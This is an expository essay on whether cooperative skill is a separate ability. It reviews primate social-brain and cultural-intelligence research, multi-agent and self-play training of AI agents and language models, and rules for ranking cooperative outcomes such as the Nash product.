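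Other animals are a harder problem because they react. In Humphrey's view, Robinson Crusoe's life became more difficult when Friday arrived. As in chess, a plan has to allow for different replies. If two animals each have three options at every turn, one move and one reply make 9 possible sequences, and two moves and two replies make 81. The animals also have to plan using evidence that is ambiguous and soon out of date.

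Living in a group helps animals because the young can learn from the old, but it also creates rivals for food and mates. Animals that outwit their rivals have more offspring, who then have to outwit each other, so the intelligence they need keeps rising. Humphrey calls this a "ratchet". It stops when social life takes up too much time, since an animal that socialises all morning has to find food twice as efficiently in the afternoon.

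Humphrey believes that the same intelligence later produced philosophy and science. He sees traces of its social origin in people's mistakes, such as a gambler who keeps betting on red as if the roulette wheel would eventually give in. Social intelligence may also have helped people discover farming, because a gardener and a plant adjust to each other a little as two people do. He did not test these suggestions, but he proposed a test of the main idea. An animal would get what it wanted only by adapting to a partner, perhaps a computer-controlled one, whose behaviour kept changing. If he was right, this test of social skill should also measure high-level intelligence.

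### Rivals, allies and the size of the group

Byrne and Whiten's 1988 book *Machiavellian Intelligence* gave its name to a version of this view that stresses competition. *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution* (González-Forero and Gardner, 2018) describes the important challenges in this version as manipulating others, avoiding manipulation and forming alliances to defeat rivals. In 2004, Byrne and Corp reported that primates with a larger neocortex, the outer part of the brain, deceive each other more often. But an alliance is also a form of cooperation. Two weak monkeys trying to drive off a strong one have to predict what each other will do, as well as what their opponent will do.

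Robin Dunbar's social brain hypothesis concerns the number of relationships an animal has to manage. A group of 5 contains 10 pairs, while a group of 50 contains 1,225. Dunbar compared the typical group size of each kind of primate with its neocortex ratio, the volume of the neocortex divided by the volume of the rest of the brain. Dunbar, in *The Social Brain Hypothesis Thirty Years On*, gives this equation for primates as a whole:

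log₁₀(group size) = 0.42 + 2.44 × log₁₀(neocortex ratio)

If one species has twice the neocortex ratio of another, the equation predicts groups about 5.4 times as large. The human ratio is about 4.1, which gives a group of 82. The well-known "Dunbar's number" of 150 needs a steeper line. Dunbar argues that primates fall into four grades, each with its own line, and that a single line through all of them comes out too flat. For the grade that contains apes and humans, he gives:

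log₁₀(group size) = −0.95 + 5.11 × log₁₀(neocortex ratio)

The line predicts a human group size of 152, but it appears to include humans, whose group size it is supposed to predict. Dunbar's equation for apes alone gives about 140, but his chart has only four points for apes (gibbons, gorillas, orangutans and chimpanzees), so the prediction rests on very little data.

Lindenfors, Wartel and Lind (2021), in *'Dunbar's number' deconstructed*, repeated the calculation with larger datasets and several methods. Their estimates of human group size ranged from 16 to 109. The model they consider the best test gave 69, with a 95% interval from 4 to 292. They conclude that specifying any one number is futile.

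Dunbar replies that they ignored the grades and calculated the wrong interval. He says they should have given the range for the human average, not the range for all possible human groups. But every point in the data is an average for a whole species or genus, so predicting the average for one more species requires the wider interval, which runs from 26 to 246 even for Dunbar's own all-primate line. Dunbar also cites many studies in which human communities and personal networks average around 150 people. Even if they do, that does not show that anyone could have predicted the number from brain size.

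The social brain hypothesis could be true even if the number is wrong, because it requires only that the demands of group life made primate brains larger.

### Diet or company

The more serious challenge is that diet may explain brain size better than social life does. DeCasien, Williams and Higham (2017), in *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality*, compared more than 140 primate species, over three times as many as earlier studies. After allowing for body size, they found that fruit-eaters had larger brains than leaf-eaters, and that measures of social life did not predict brain size. Fruit-eaters have to remember which trees will be ripe and when, while leaves are easier to find. In a summary on TheScienceBreaker, the researchers suggest that intelligence for obtaining food may have come first in humans too, and that social skills later built on it.

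Fruit also supplies more energy than leaves, so it may have fuelled large brains without being the reason they evolved. Dunbar takes this view, and thinks that the need for larger groups favoured larger brains, which then favoured richer diets. He supports it with path analysis, a method that compares how well different chains of causes fit the data. Dunbar (2024), in *The social brain hypothesis*, adds that brain size predicts group size in all but five of more than 50 published analyses.

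That count is weaker evidence than it seems, because most attempts to repeat the finding used the same brain data, as Lindenfors and colleagues point out. The correlation also fits more than one explanation. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles (2025) note in *Why did the human brain size evolve?* that brains may have grown for some other reason and then allowed animals to live in larger groups. Dunbar stresses that the answer depends on whether researchers try to explain brain size or group size. He thinks biological theory determines which they should choose, but that theory is what they are trying to test.

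Some of the conflict arises because studies use different measures of brain size. Shultz and Dunbar (2022), in *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates*, reviewed 44 analyses and found that social life was associated with the size of the neocortex and of the whole brain, while diet was associated with brain size relative to body size. Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues (2022), in *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution*, concluded that both influenced how brain size evolved.

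Recent work on other animals is just as divided. *Social fish have larger brains and greater relative telencephalon sizes* (2025) supports the social brain hypothesis by comparing wild fish of the same species. *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* (2026) finds the opposite in the group that includes octopuses and squid. Large brains can apparently evolve for reasons that have little to do with social life, though octopuses are so distantly related to primates that they are weak evidence about human ancestors.

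Tests of behaviour are more relevant than brain size. *Social animals have more social smarts* (2013) describes an experiment at Duke University in which lemurs from six species could take food from a plate that a person was watching or from one that nobody was watching. Lemurs from species with larger groups were more likely to steal from the unwatched plate. Group size did not predict how well the species did on a non-social test of self-control. This fits poorly with Humphrey's theory, which implies that social and non-social abilities should improve together. Social life does not always improve social skill either. *Tolerant and despotic macaques show divergent temperament but similar theory of mind* (2025) found no great difference in understanding of other minds between macaques with relaxed societies and those with strict ones.

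### Children, chimpanzees and orangutans

By contrast, supporters of the cultural intelligence hypothesis think humans evolved special skills for learning from others and taking part in a culture, and that these skills gave them access to what the group already knew.

In 2007, Esther Herrmann and colleagues tested this by giving the same set of tasks to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The physical tasks included keeping track of hidden rewards, comparing quantities and using a tool. In the social tasks, participants had to copy a solution, understand gestures or work out what someone was trying to do. The table shows the average share of correct answers.

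| | Physical tasks | Social tasks |
|---|---|---|
| **Children** | 68% | 74% |
| **Chimpanzees** | 68% | 36% |
| **Orangutans** | 59% | 33% |

The children scored about twice as high as the chimpanzees on social tasks but no better on physical ones. If humans simply had more general intelligence, the children should have done better on both. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that their results did not support a general-intelligence explanation, according to *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* (2020). However, all the experimenters were human, so the apes, unlike the children, had to understand a member of another species. The chimpanzees were also about ten years old on average, while the children still had most of their development ahead of them, which makes the equal physical scores hard to interpret.

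A later comparison avoids the first problem, because both species were apes facing human experimenters. *Differences in the Cognitive Skills of Bonobos and Chimpanzees* (2010) used 16 tasks covering social and physical skills. Bonobos are more cooperative than chimpanzees and rarely use tools in the wild. They did better on tasks about other minds, and the chimpanzees did better on tasks about tools and physical causes. Such opposite differences between two closely related species would be surprising if social and physical skill were the same ability.

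Michael Tomasello, one of Herrmann's co-authors, traces the human difference to "shared intentionality". *Life history impacts on infancy and the evolution of human social cognition* (2023) quotes his definition of it as "collaborative interactions in which participants share psychological states with one another". When a child and an adult build a tower, both want the tower, both know they are building it together, and each can help with the other's part. This resembles the philosophers' accounts of shared intention, but Tomasello treats it as a set of skills and motives that humans evolved, so it combines cooperative capability with cooperative disposition. The 2023 paper objects that the benefits of cooperation today cannot explain why shared intentionality evolved in human ancestors and not in those of chimpanzees, because natural selection does not look ahead.

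In another version of the cultural hypothesis, learning from others also makes animals better at solving problems alone. *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems and colleagues, 2016) compared Sumatran orangutans, which are sociable in the wild, with the more solitary Bornean species. All the animals lived in zoos, so their surroundings were similar. The Sumatrans were better at solving problems, as this version predicts. They also explored more cautiously and less roughly, which may have helped them. Because the study compared only two species, other differences between them could also explain the result.

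Culture could even explain why brain size and group size go together. In *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (2018), Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues model brains as organs for storing and managing knowledge. A larger group has more knowledge to learn from, so large groups and large brains can each favour the evolution of the other, even if keeping track of relationships is easy. But in *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?* (2017), Dunbar and Shultz argue that living in groups has too many disadvantages for animals to do it only to exchange information. They also cite a study of baboons in which foraging skill at age one predicted lifetime reproductive success, which suggests that baboons learn the skills that matter before they have had much time to learn from the group.

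### A model of human brain growth

González-Forero and Gardner simulated human evolution. In their model, females divide their energy between growing a brain, growing the rest of the body and reproducing. A larger brain can hold more skills, and skills bring in energy, but brain tissue takes a lot of energy to maintain. Each female faces a mixture of four kinds of challenge: alone against nature, with a partner against nature, alone against one rival, and with a partner against two rivals. They tried many mixtures to see which would produce brains and bodies of human size.

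The best match had 60% of challenges alone against nature, 30% with a partner against nature, 10% between groups and almost none between individuals. It gave an adult brain of 1.28 kg, compared with a real average of 1.31 kg. The percentages describe the mixture of problems, not how much of the growth each type caused. More cooperation made brains smaller, because individuals could rely on a partner's skills. Suppose an animal uses 10 units of energy learning to crack nuts and gets 16 back, for a gain of 6. If a partner who already cracks nuts will share 8 units, the animal gains more by not learning.

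Competition did not work like Humphrey's ratchet either. As rivals improved, extra skill brought in less energy. Some contests between individuals produced large brains on bodies smaller than real humans'. In others, growing a brain stopped being worthwhile and the animals put their energy into breeding early.

In the model, ecological challenges produced human-sized brains only if individuals could keep gaining a lot from each new skill. González-Forero and Gardner suggest that culture made this possible by giving the young more to learn. McElreath (2018), in *Sizing up human brain evolution*, calls ecology the clear winner but points out that the model does not include culture, so the link to culture remains speculative. The model also leaves out lasting relationships, which Dunbar thinks large brains are for. It shows that human-sized brains could have evolved without pressure from such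 relationships, but it does not show that they did.

González-Forero (2024), in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, extended the model to follow evolution step by step. Selection favoured fertility late in development rather than large brains directly, and brains grew because the two were genetically linked. The link appeared only when the environment was difficult and individuals kept gaining from learning. This result follows partly from the model's assumptions. Survival is constant and fertility depends only on reproductive tissue, so a brain can affect the number of offspring only through the energy it brings in. But the model shows how an organ that uses a lot of energy could become large as a by-product of selection on another trait.

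### Whether cooperative skill could be separated

Each account suggests something different about what researchers would find if they tested individuals for cooperative skill.

| Account | What selection favoured | What tests might show |
|---|---|---|
| Humphrey | One intelligence for living with others and outwitting them | Social and general scores almost the same |
| Machiavellian | Manipulation and alliances | Skilled cooperators are also skilled deceivers |
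| Social brain | Special skills for managing relationships | A partly separate social ability |
| Cultural intelligence | Special skills for learning from others | Separate abilities in small children, harder to separate later |
| Ecological | Skill at obtaining food | Cooperation is one use of general intelligence, or a later addition |

Only Humphrey's account clearly implies that a separate score for social skill would be pointless. Even on his account, the disposition to cooperate could vary independently of social skill, because he says social cleverness is tempered by sympathy, the tendency to make a partner's goals partly one's own. The Machiavellian account is more troubling for anyone who wants to advance cooperation selectively, since an animal that can predict an ally can use the same skill on a victim. If the cultural account is right, test results may depend on age. A child who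 is good at learning from others will pick up more arithmetic and toolmaking, so social and nonsocial scores may rise together by adulthood even if they began as measures of separate abilities.

The ecological account still leaves room for a distinct cooperative skill. In González-Forero and Gardner's best match, individuals faced 40% of their challenges with a partner. They point out that this cooperation could have shaped how people think even if it did not enlarge their brains.

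None of these histories can settle how the abilities are organised now, because an ability that evolved for one purpose can take on others, and parts of it can specialise. Dunbar defends his number with a similar argument, that brain size might still limit how many relationships an animal can manage even if primate brains had grown only because bodies did. *Linking the evolution of two prefrontal brain regions* (2024) examined two regions at the front of the primate brain that help with planning and self-control. Both were larger in species that travelled further each day, a sign of difficult foraging. Population density, a rough measure of social demands, was about as important as travel for one region but had no clear effect on the other. The sizes of the two regions were also closely correlated, so the evidence fits a shared origin with some specialisation.

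Comparisons between species also cannot show how abilities vary within one. Suppose three species average 20, 50 and 80 on social tasks and have the same averages on physical tasks. The two skills correlate perfectly across species, but the individuals with the best social scores in each species may be no better than the rest at physical tasks. To find out, researchers have to test many individuals of the same species, as psychologists have done with people. AI systems need their own tests because even those that learn among other agents have a different history from any primate, so their social and general abilities could be linked or separate regardless of what is true of apes.

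## The view that training AI systems together can produce general intelligence

Developers can give AI systems a social history by training them together, even though these systems have no primate ancestors. *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) suggests that this could lead to more general intelligence, because agents that adapt to each other keep creating new problems to solve. The paper calls such a sequence of problems an autocurriculum.

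Their first example is a player alone with a 19-by-19 grid, who places black stones to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to put stones all along the edge, and once the player has found it, there is nothing left to learn. If a second player places a white stone after every black one, the game becomes Go, which has occupied people for thousands of years.

Leibo and colleagues thought that much AI research was limited because it trained agents alone. Agents learned to find their way through mazes or pass memory tests, but they could become only as clever as those environments required. Building new environments took researchers about as much work as designing video games. If intelligence is the ability to do well in a wide range of environments, as Legg and Hutter define it, a shortage of environments limits how intelligent an agent can become.

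### How rivals create problems for each other

An agent has to learn which strategy to use and how to carry it out, so a change in its opponents' strategy can require it to learn new skills. Suppose a football team starts defending close to its own goal. Its opponents' short passes stop working, so they would do better to shoot from a distance, but first they have to learn to do this well. Once they can, the defenders have to move forward to block the shots, which requires them to learn better tackling.

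A reinforcement learner normally has to choose between using actions that already work and trying others that might work better. In an autocurriculum, it may reach new situations just by pursuing the highest reward it knows of, because its rivals keep making its old actions less rewarding. This can lead it to abandon a mediocre strategy it would otherwise have kept.

But agents trained together can keep changing without improving. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent facing an opponent who always plays rock learns to play paper. The opponent then learns scissors, the agent learns rock, and after a few more changes both are back where they started. Similar cycles can occur in more complex games when agents forget how to beat an old strategy, which can then start winning again. To prevent this, developers usually train an agent against many of its earlier versions as well as the latest.

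### Problems inside a group

Groups also create problems for themselves. Suppose ten fishers share a lake. A fisher who overfishes catches an extra 10 now but reduces every fisher's later catch, including their own, by 2. That fisher gains 8 overall, while the group loses 10. If all ten overfish, each gains 10 and loses 20, and no fisher can prevent this by holding back alone.

A fine of more than 8 would remove the temptation, but someone has to patrol the lake, and each owner would rather leave that to the others. If they hire a warden, they have to make sure the warden doesn't take bribes. Leibo and colleagues expect every such solution to create another problem. Cooperation can therefore produce an autocurriculum too, in which groups need increasingly elaborate institutions. They cite simulations in which some agents learned to punish others for taking too much of a shared resource. Such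 punishment is only the first step in the sequence, and they leave open how to test whether the later steps would follow.

Leibo and colleagues also doubt that autocurricula are enough to produce general intelligence, because other animals compete and cooperate without developing science. They suggest that humans escaped the cycles because human cultures preserve what earlier generations discovered.

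### Go, hide-and-seek and XLand

The simplest autocurriculum is self-play, in which an agent trains against copies of itself and so always has an opponent of about the right strength. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero repeatedly searched ahead to find better moves than its current judgement suggested, then used the resulting games to improve that judgement. It rediscovered several standard sequences of moves that human experts use, and later dropped some for new variations. Self-play can go on producing new ideas in a game as rich as Go, but the skills it teaches are of little use outside board games.

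Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) at OpenAI looked for a wider range of skills in a simulated physical world. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, they had one to three hiders play hide-and-seek against one to three seekers, among walls, movable boxes and two ramps. Agents could lock objects in place so that the other team could not move them. At each step, every hider received +1 if all hiders were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. Seekers received the opposite. For the first 40% of each game, the seekers could not move and nobody received rewards.

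| Games played | What the agents had learned |
|---|---|
| At first | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| About 25 million | Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock them |
| About 100 million | Seekers use ramps to jump into the shelters |
| About 110 million | Hiders take the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them there |
| About 380 million | Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter |
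| Later | Hiders lock all the boxes before building |

The agents never received a reward for touching a box or a ramp, so the only pressure to use them came from the other team. Baker and colleagues had not expected the last two stages. Agents could ride a box only because they were able to move themselves without touching the ground.

To test whether the agents had learned more general skills, the researchers trained them further on five new tasks in the same world. They compared the results with those of agents trained from scratch and agents previously rewarded for exploring. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better than both groups on three tasks. They did slightly worse than the exploring agents at counting hidden objects. At building a shelter around an object, they did no better in the end than agents trained from scratch and took slightly longer to learn, although they had built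 shelters in millions of games. Baker and colleagues suspect that the agents' skills were too closely tied to hide-and-seek to be separated and reused. They also think that the game as designed will probably not produce a seventh stage. An autocurriculum can therefore run out of new problems if its environment allows only a limited number of strategies.

DeepMind tried to remove that limit with XLand, which varied the environment, the goals and the co-players. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes how XLand generated three-dimensional worlds and games for up to three players. A goal might be to hold a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one. Players could see their own goals but not each other's. DeepMind trained five generations of agents, and the best agent from each generation helped to teach the next and joined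 its pool of co-players.

The final agent earned at least some reward in every test task that a person could complete, none of which had appeared in training. It could also play hide-and-seek and capture the flag without having practised them. In one test, it had to reach a higher floor that had no ramp leading to it. It threw objects around until a slab landed against the upper floor, then froze it in place and walked up it. Stooke and colleagues are not sure whether the agent was looking for a way up or just moving objects around for lack of a better option.

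XLand is weaker evidence for autocurricula than its results suggest, because some of the problems came from a separate program rather than from co-players. This program generated tasks and kept those that were neither too easy nor too hard for the agent at that point. When the researchers removed this selection, performance fell by about 65%. The new tasks also had the same physics, controls and kinds of object as the old ones. An agent that can play capture the flag in XLand after learning other games there has generalised a long way, but not to tasks outside XLand such as arithmetic or reading a contract.

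### Language models that play against themselves

A language model can attempt many tasks unrelated to the game it trained on, so it is easier to test for general skills. However, *SPADE* (2026) points out that self-play is harder with language, where rewards are rare and the possible situations are open-ended.

In *SPIRAL* (2025), Liu, Yu and colleagues trained models on tic-tac-toe, a negotiation game and a very simple form of poker. In each, one player's gain was the other's loss. The same model played both sides and received a reward only at the end of a game. The researchers compared each result with the model's average in that role, so that the advantage of moving first in tic-tac-toe would not be mistaken for skill. Without this correction, the models gradually stopped writing out their reasoning and just named a move.

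They then tested the models on eight sets of questions, mostly in mathematics and science, that were not used in training. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Before | After self-play | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 44.5 | 10.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 49.6 | 10.1 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 33.8 | 8.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.9 | 2.0 |
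| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 61.8 | 1.4 |

The three models with large gains were "base" models, which had learned to predict text but had little or no training in answering questions. The other two already had such training and gained much less. So self-play may mostly have taught the base models to reason step by step before answering, which developers can also teach in other ways. Training on poker alone raised the smallest Qwen model's score to 43.4, so the other two games added only about one point.

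Liu and colleagues also tested whether the opponent mattered. Training against random moves did not help. A model that trained against a fixed opponent, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, went from winning none of its games to winning 62.5%, but its reasoning improved less than with self-play. Imitating 25,000 games played by a larger model raised the smallest Qwen model's score to 39.7, compared with 44.5 for self-play. These controls are good evidence that training against an opponent that improves along with the learner helps.

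A later experiment separates the effect of playing games from the effect of imitating good reasoning. In *GameSmith*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write 26 new games and added them to the three from SPIRAL. Models first imitated a larger model's reasoning as it played these games, then improved through self-play. As a control, other models imitated the same amount of the larger model's reasoning about ordinary logic and mathematics problems. The scores are averages over 13 sets of questions.

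| Model | At the start | After imitating reasoning on ordinary problems | After imitating reasoning in games | After imitation in games and self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5 | 60.8 | 62.5 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5 | 67.2 | 70.3 | 73.1 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 43.1 | 53.7 | 47.9 | 48.8 |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.3 | 61.8 | 65.1 | 65.4 |

Imitation accounts for 17 of the 19.4 points the first model gained. Self-play adds between 0.3 and 2.8 points across the four models. Games were a slightly better source of reasoning than ordinary problems for three models and a clearly worse one for Mistral-Nemo. When Li and colleagues had models imitate the moves without the reasoning, all four did much worse than at the start. The reasoning was evidently the useful part, and the larger model had learned most of it elsewhere.

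Training on a wider variety of games seems to help. With the amount of training fixed, the smallest model's score rose from 59.1 to 63.5 when the number of game families increased from 4 to 23. In *Stratagem* (2026), training on several games gave the best results on six of nine benchmarks. This supports Leibo and colleagues' concern about the supply of environments, but here a language model wrote the new games, and the players had no part in creating them.

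Skills learned through self-play can still be fragile. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) warns of "brittle competence" and of progress that reverses when several agents learn together.

### How much multi-agent training contributed to the models of 2026

The leading companies don't publish complete training recipes, so outsiders can't measure what multi-agent training contributed to their strongest models. It probably contributed much less than text and single-agent tasks did. In all the language-model experiments above, self-play began with a model that had already learned to read, calculate and follow rules from a vast amount of text. Self-play raised the scores of models that could already reason well by a few points.

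Histories of the field also emphasise methods that do not require a co-player. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) describes how human feedback taught models to follow instructions, and how training on longer reasoning then improved their mathematics and programming.

Some multi-agent training already exists. The *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on programming tasks, in which an agent may split its work among several sub-agents. These sub-agents have to coordinate, but they work on one task for one user, so they have no rivals to adapt to and little reason to compete with each other.

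A fair comparison would give agents that learn together and agents that learn alone the same amount of experience. *s³* (2026) does this with small language models, updating the first kind on 128 teams of four and the second on 512 single agents. A company could do the same with a much larger model, though it would be expensive.

Supporters of autocurricula could reply that human text is the product of people competing and cooperating for thousands of years. A model that learns from it gets the results of that process without repeating it. This is compatible with Leibo and colleagues' account of where human intelligence came from, but it weakens the case for training AI systems together. Their argument would matter more if models had learned most of what human text can teach them and needed new problems.

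### Learning to cooperate by competing

Leibo and colleagues argue that rivalry between groups can solve problems within them. An insect colony whose members work together tends to beat one whose members compete with each other, so rivalry between colonies favours cooperation within each colony.

The same can happen in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose Anna and Ben are competing with another pair for a prize of 4, which the pair with the higher total wins and splits equally. The other pair has a total of 5, and a tie wins nothing. If Anna and Ben both cooperate, their total is 6, so each gets 3 plus 2 from the prize. If Anna defects while Ben cooperates, she gets 4 and the pair doesn't win the prize. Cooperation is now her best reply to cooperation, while defection is still her best reply to defection, so the rivalry has turned their dilemma into a Stag Hunt.

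Hide-and-seek shows only part of this effect. The hiders learned to divide up the work, and teams of two locked 25% more boxes than a single hider, while teams of three locked 36% more. But all the hiders received the same reward, so they had no incentive to defect.

Agents in XLand sometimes had conflicting interests. Stooke and colleagues tested them in a version of Chicken, where each could either cooperate or try to dominate. As training went on, agents cooperated more with copies of themselves but became more likely to dominate versions with much less training. The researchers suggest that less capable partners may be harder to cooperate with. The agents may also have learned that trying to dominate a weak partner was less risky. Either way, testing them only with equal partners would have made them look more cooperative than they were.

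If competition and cooperation require separate skills, agents that train on cooperative games should make better teammates than agents that train on competitive ones. In *MARSHAL*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained a model on tic-tac-toe, simple poker and a small version of the cooperative card game Hanabi, either separately or together. They then had several copies of the model answer mathematics and science questions, debating in one system and working together in another. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers.

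| Games in training | Debating | Working together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.5 | 79.1 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 75.0 | 80.2 |
| Poker | 74.5 | 81.5 |
| Hanabi | 73.7 | 81.5 |
| All three | 76.0 | 82.2 |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that the model learned distinct skills for competing and cooperating. The debating scores fit this, since training on either competitive game helped more than training on Hanabi, the cooperative one. But when copies of the model worked together, poker helped exactly as much as Hanabi. The differences are also small. The largest gain on one mathematics exam was 10 points, or three of its 30 questions. A model trained on all three games also gained about two points when it answered alone, so some of the improvement is probably just better reasoning.

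The choice of games matters for training cooperative agents. The Cooperative AI Foundation helped to fund SPIRAL, but all of SPIRAL's games are zero-sum, including the negotiation game. A buyer and seller who learned to bargain this way would have practised only getting the better of each other, not finding a price that benefits both. If agents do learn to cooperate best by competing, developers may find it hard to produce good partners without also producing formidable opponents, some of them skilled at coercion.

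Researchers could test this by training teams on the same shared task with and without a rival team. Each member should have its own reward, so that it can gain by letting the team down. After training, each agent would work with unfamiliar partners, some easy to exploit. If the agents that had faced rivals cooperated better with equals but also took more from easily exploited partners, the skills of cooperating and exploiting would have developed together.

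## Which outcomes count as successful cooperation

A researcher needs a rule for ranking results to say that one team has cooperated better than another. If the members all want the same thing, their common score is enough. If their interests partly conflict, an agent that ranks first under one reasonable rule may rank last under another.

Suppose Anna and Ben each own a workshop and could share an expensive machine. Schedule A is worth 10 to Anna and 2 to Ben, B is worth 7 and 4, and C is worth 5 and 5. If they can't agree on a schedule, they don't get the machine, and both get 0. In the table, *a* and *b* are Anna's and Ben's payoffs from a schedule, and *x* and *y* are their payoffs if they fail to agree (both 0 for now).

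| Standard | Score | A (10, 2) | B (7, 4) | C (5, 5) | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | *a* + *b* | 12 | 11 | 10 | A |
| Pareto efficiency | Is every alternative worse for someone? | Yes | Yes | Yes | All pass |
| Nash product | (*a* − *x*) × (*b* − *y*) | 20 | 28 | 25 | B |
| Worst-off | The smaller of *a* − *x* and *b* − *y* | 2 | 4 | 5 | C |
| Equal shares | Gap between *a* and *b* (smaller is better) | 8 | 3 | 0 | C |
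| Avoiding conflict | Did they reach a deal? | Yes | Yes | Yes | All pass |

Adding payoffs requires a common unit, such as money. If Anna can pay Ben, the sum is a good guide. They could choose A and she could give him 2.5, leaving her with 7.5 and him with 4.5, so both would do better than under B. Without such payments, the sum doesn't reflect who gets what. A schedule worth 13 to Anna and nothing to Ben would have a higher sum than any of the three.

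Judging Pareto efficiency requires only each person's own ranking of the outcomes and a complete list of what was possible, not a common unit. The criterion identifies waste but doesn't help Anna and Ben choose between their schedules. It can also give odd results. A schedule worth 4.9 to each of them would fail because C is slightly better for both, while the very unequal A passes.

The Nash product, named after the mathematician John Nash, multiplies the two people's gains, so a deal that gives one of them nothing scores zero. The gains are measured against what would happen if the talks failed, and a threat can change that. Suppose Anna can threaten to leave Ben at −6 unless they agree. The products become 80, 70 and 55, so A is now rated the best schedule, and Anna benefits from her threat. Even without threats, making a schedule better for one person can leave that person worse off.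 If A becomes worth 3 to Ben instead of 2, its product rises to 30. A then replaces B as the best schedule, and Ben gets 3 instead of 4.

The worst-off rule and equal shares both require measuring Anna's and Ben's gains in a common unit. Under the worst-off rule, only the worst-off person's gain counts, so C beats a schedule worth 100 to Anna and 4.9 to Ben. Equality is a poor standard by itself because Anna and Ben also get equal shares, 0 each, if they fail to agree.

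Avoiding conflict is the easiest standard to apply, since an observer only has to see whether the parties made a deal or fought. But an agent that accepted every offer would fully meet this standard, even if its user ended up with almost nothing.

*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) compares several of these rules with one from the economists Kalai and Smorodinsky, under which each person should get the same fraction of the most they could hope to gain. Anna could hope for 10 and Ben for 5. B comes closest to equal fractions, with 70% for her and 80% for him. Adding a fourth schedule, worth 1 to Anna and 10 to Ben, raises Ben's maximum to 10. B then gives him only 40% of his maximum, while C gives each of them 50%, so C becomes the best choice, even though the fourth schedule is not a serious candidate itself. Under the Nash product,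 B would still be best.

### Payoffs without a common unit

Multiply all of Ben's payoffs by three:

| Standard | A (10, 6) | B (7, 12) | C (5, 15) | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 16 | 19 | 20 | C |
| Nash product | 60 | 84 | 75 | B |
| Worst-off | 6 | 7 | 5 | B |
| Equal shares | 4 | 5 | 10 | A |

Of these rules, only the Nash product still chooses B, because tripling Ben's payoffs triples every product. Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule would also still choose B. Ben's preferences have not changed. With the original numbers, he would be indifferent between B and a lottery with a two-thirds chance of C and a one-third chance of A, since both are worth 4 to him. With the new numbers, both are worth 12, so he is still indifferent. His other choices would also stay the same, so nobody can tell from his behaviour which set of numbers is right.

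This is why comparing welfare between agents is difficult. Their choices show what each prefers, but not whether a gain matters more to one than to the other. Rules that ignore the units avoid this problem, but they also leave out any real difference in how much a gain matters to each agent. If the machine really did matter three times as much to Ben, perhaps because his workshop would close without it, the Nash product would still select the same outcome.

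The units are even more arbitrary for an AI system. A developer can triple all of a reinforcement learner's rewards without changing which behaviour is best for it. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (2024) therefore requires measures of an individual agent to stay the same under any change to the numbers that doesn't change its preferences. Smith and colleagues avoided comparing welfare by labelling strategies as cooperative in advance.

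### Fair-minded agents that fail to agree

Suppose Anna's agent aims for the largest total payoff and Ben's agent aims for the best outcome for whoever is worse off. Hers insists on schedule A and his on schedule C, so both get 0, although either schedule would have been better for both. Stastny and colleagues call this normative disagreement. They think it could become a problem because companies may train their agents separately, so that the agents first interact after release.

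A rule for ranking outcomes is impartial if swapping the players' names makes no difference. Some demands are unreasonable under any such rule. For example, the second player might demand an outcome that gives the players 1 and 11 over one that gives them 15 and 10, but no impartial rule ranks it higher. When a game treats both players alike, tossing a coin between their favourite outcomes is acceptable under every impartial rule.

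Successful cooperation is harder to define in games with uneven payoffs, because reasonable principles can favor different outcomes. Suppose two friends want to go to a concert together. Bach is worth 4 to one and 1 to the other, Stravinsky is worth 2 to each, and going separately is worth nothing. Bach has the larger total payoff, while Stravinsky is better for the worse-off friend. Tossing a coin to choose the concert gives them 3 and 1.5 on average, which has the highest Nash product (the two payoffs multiplied together), at 4.5 against 4 for either concert.

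Stastny and colleagues tested reinforcement learners on repeated versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma and the concert game, and on two games in which players collect coins on a grid. The Prisoner's Dilemma and one of the coin games had a single obvious cooperative outcome. The other two games had several, and the players preferred different ones. Some agents used an explicit welfare function, playing their part in the outcome it ranked highest and punishing partners who departed from that outcome. The scoring was generous, with 0 for a failure to cooperate and 1 for the best outcome under any of the welfare functions in the experiment.

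In the games with one cooperative outcome, separately trained agents usually cooperated. In the other two games, their scores fell a little when they shared a welfare function and a lot when they didn't. In the uneven coin game, one welfare function was the sum of the payoffs, and the other subtracted a penalty for inequality. A pair with different functions scored 0.12 in one arrangement of roles and 0.92 when they swapped roles. The game favors one player, so the clash may arise only when each agent follows the welfare function that suits its own side.

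As a remedy, Stastny and colleagues propose "norm-adaptive" agents, which accept several welfare functions. Before punishing a partner, such an agent checks whether the partner is following another function on the agent's own list. If so, the agent picks a function from the list again. In the pairing that had scored 0.12, making one agent norm-adaptive raised the score to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which agent it was.

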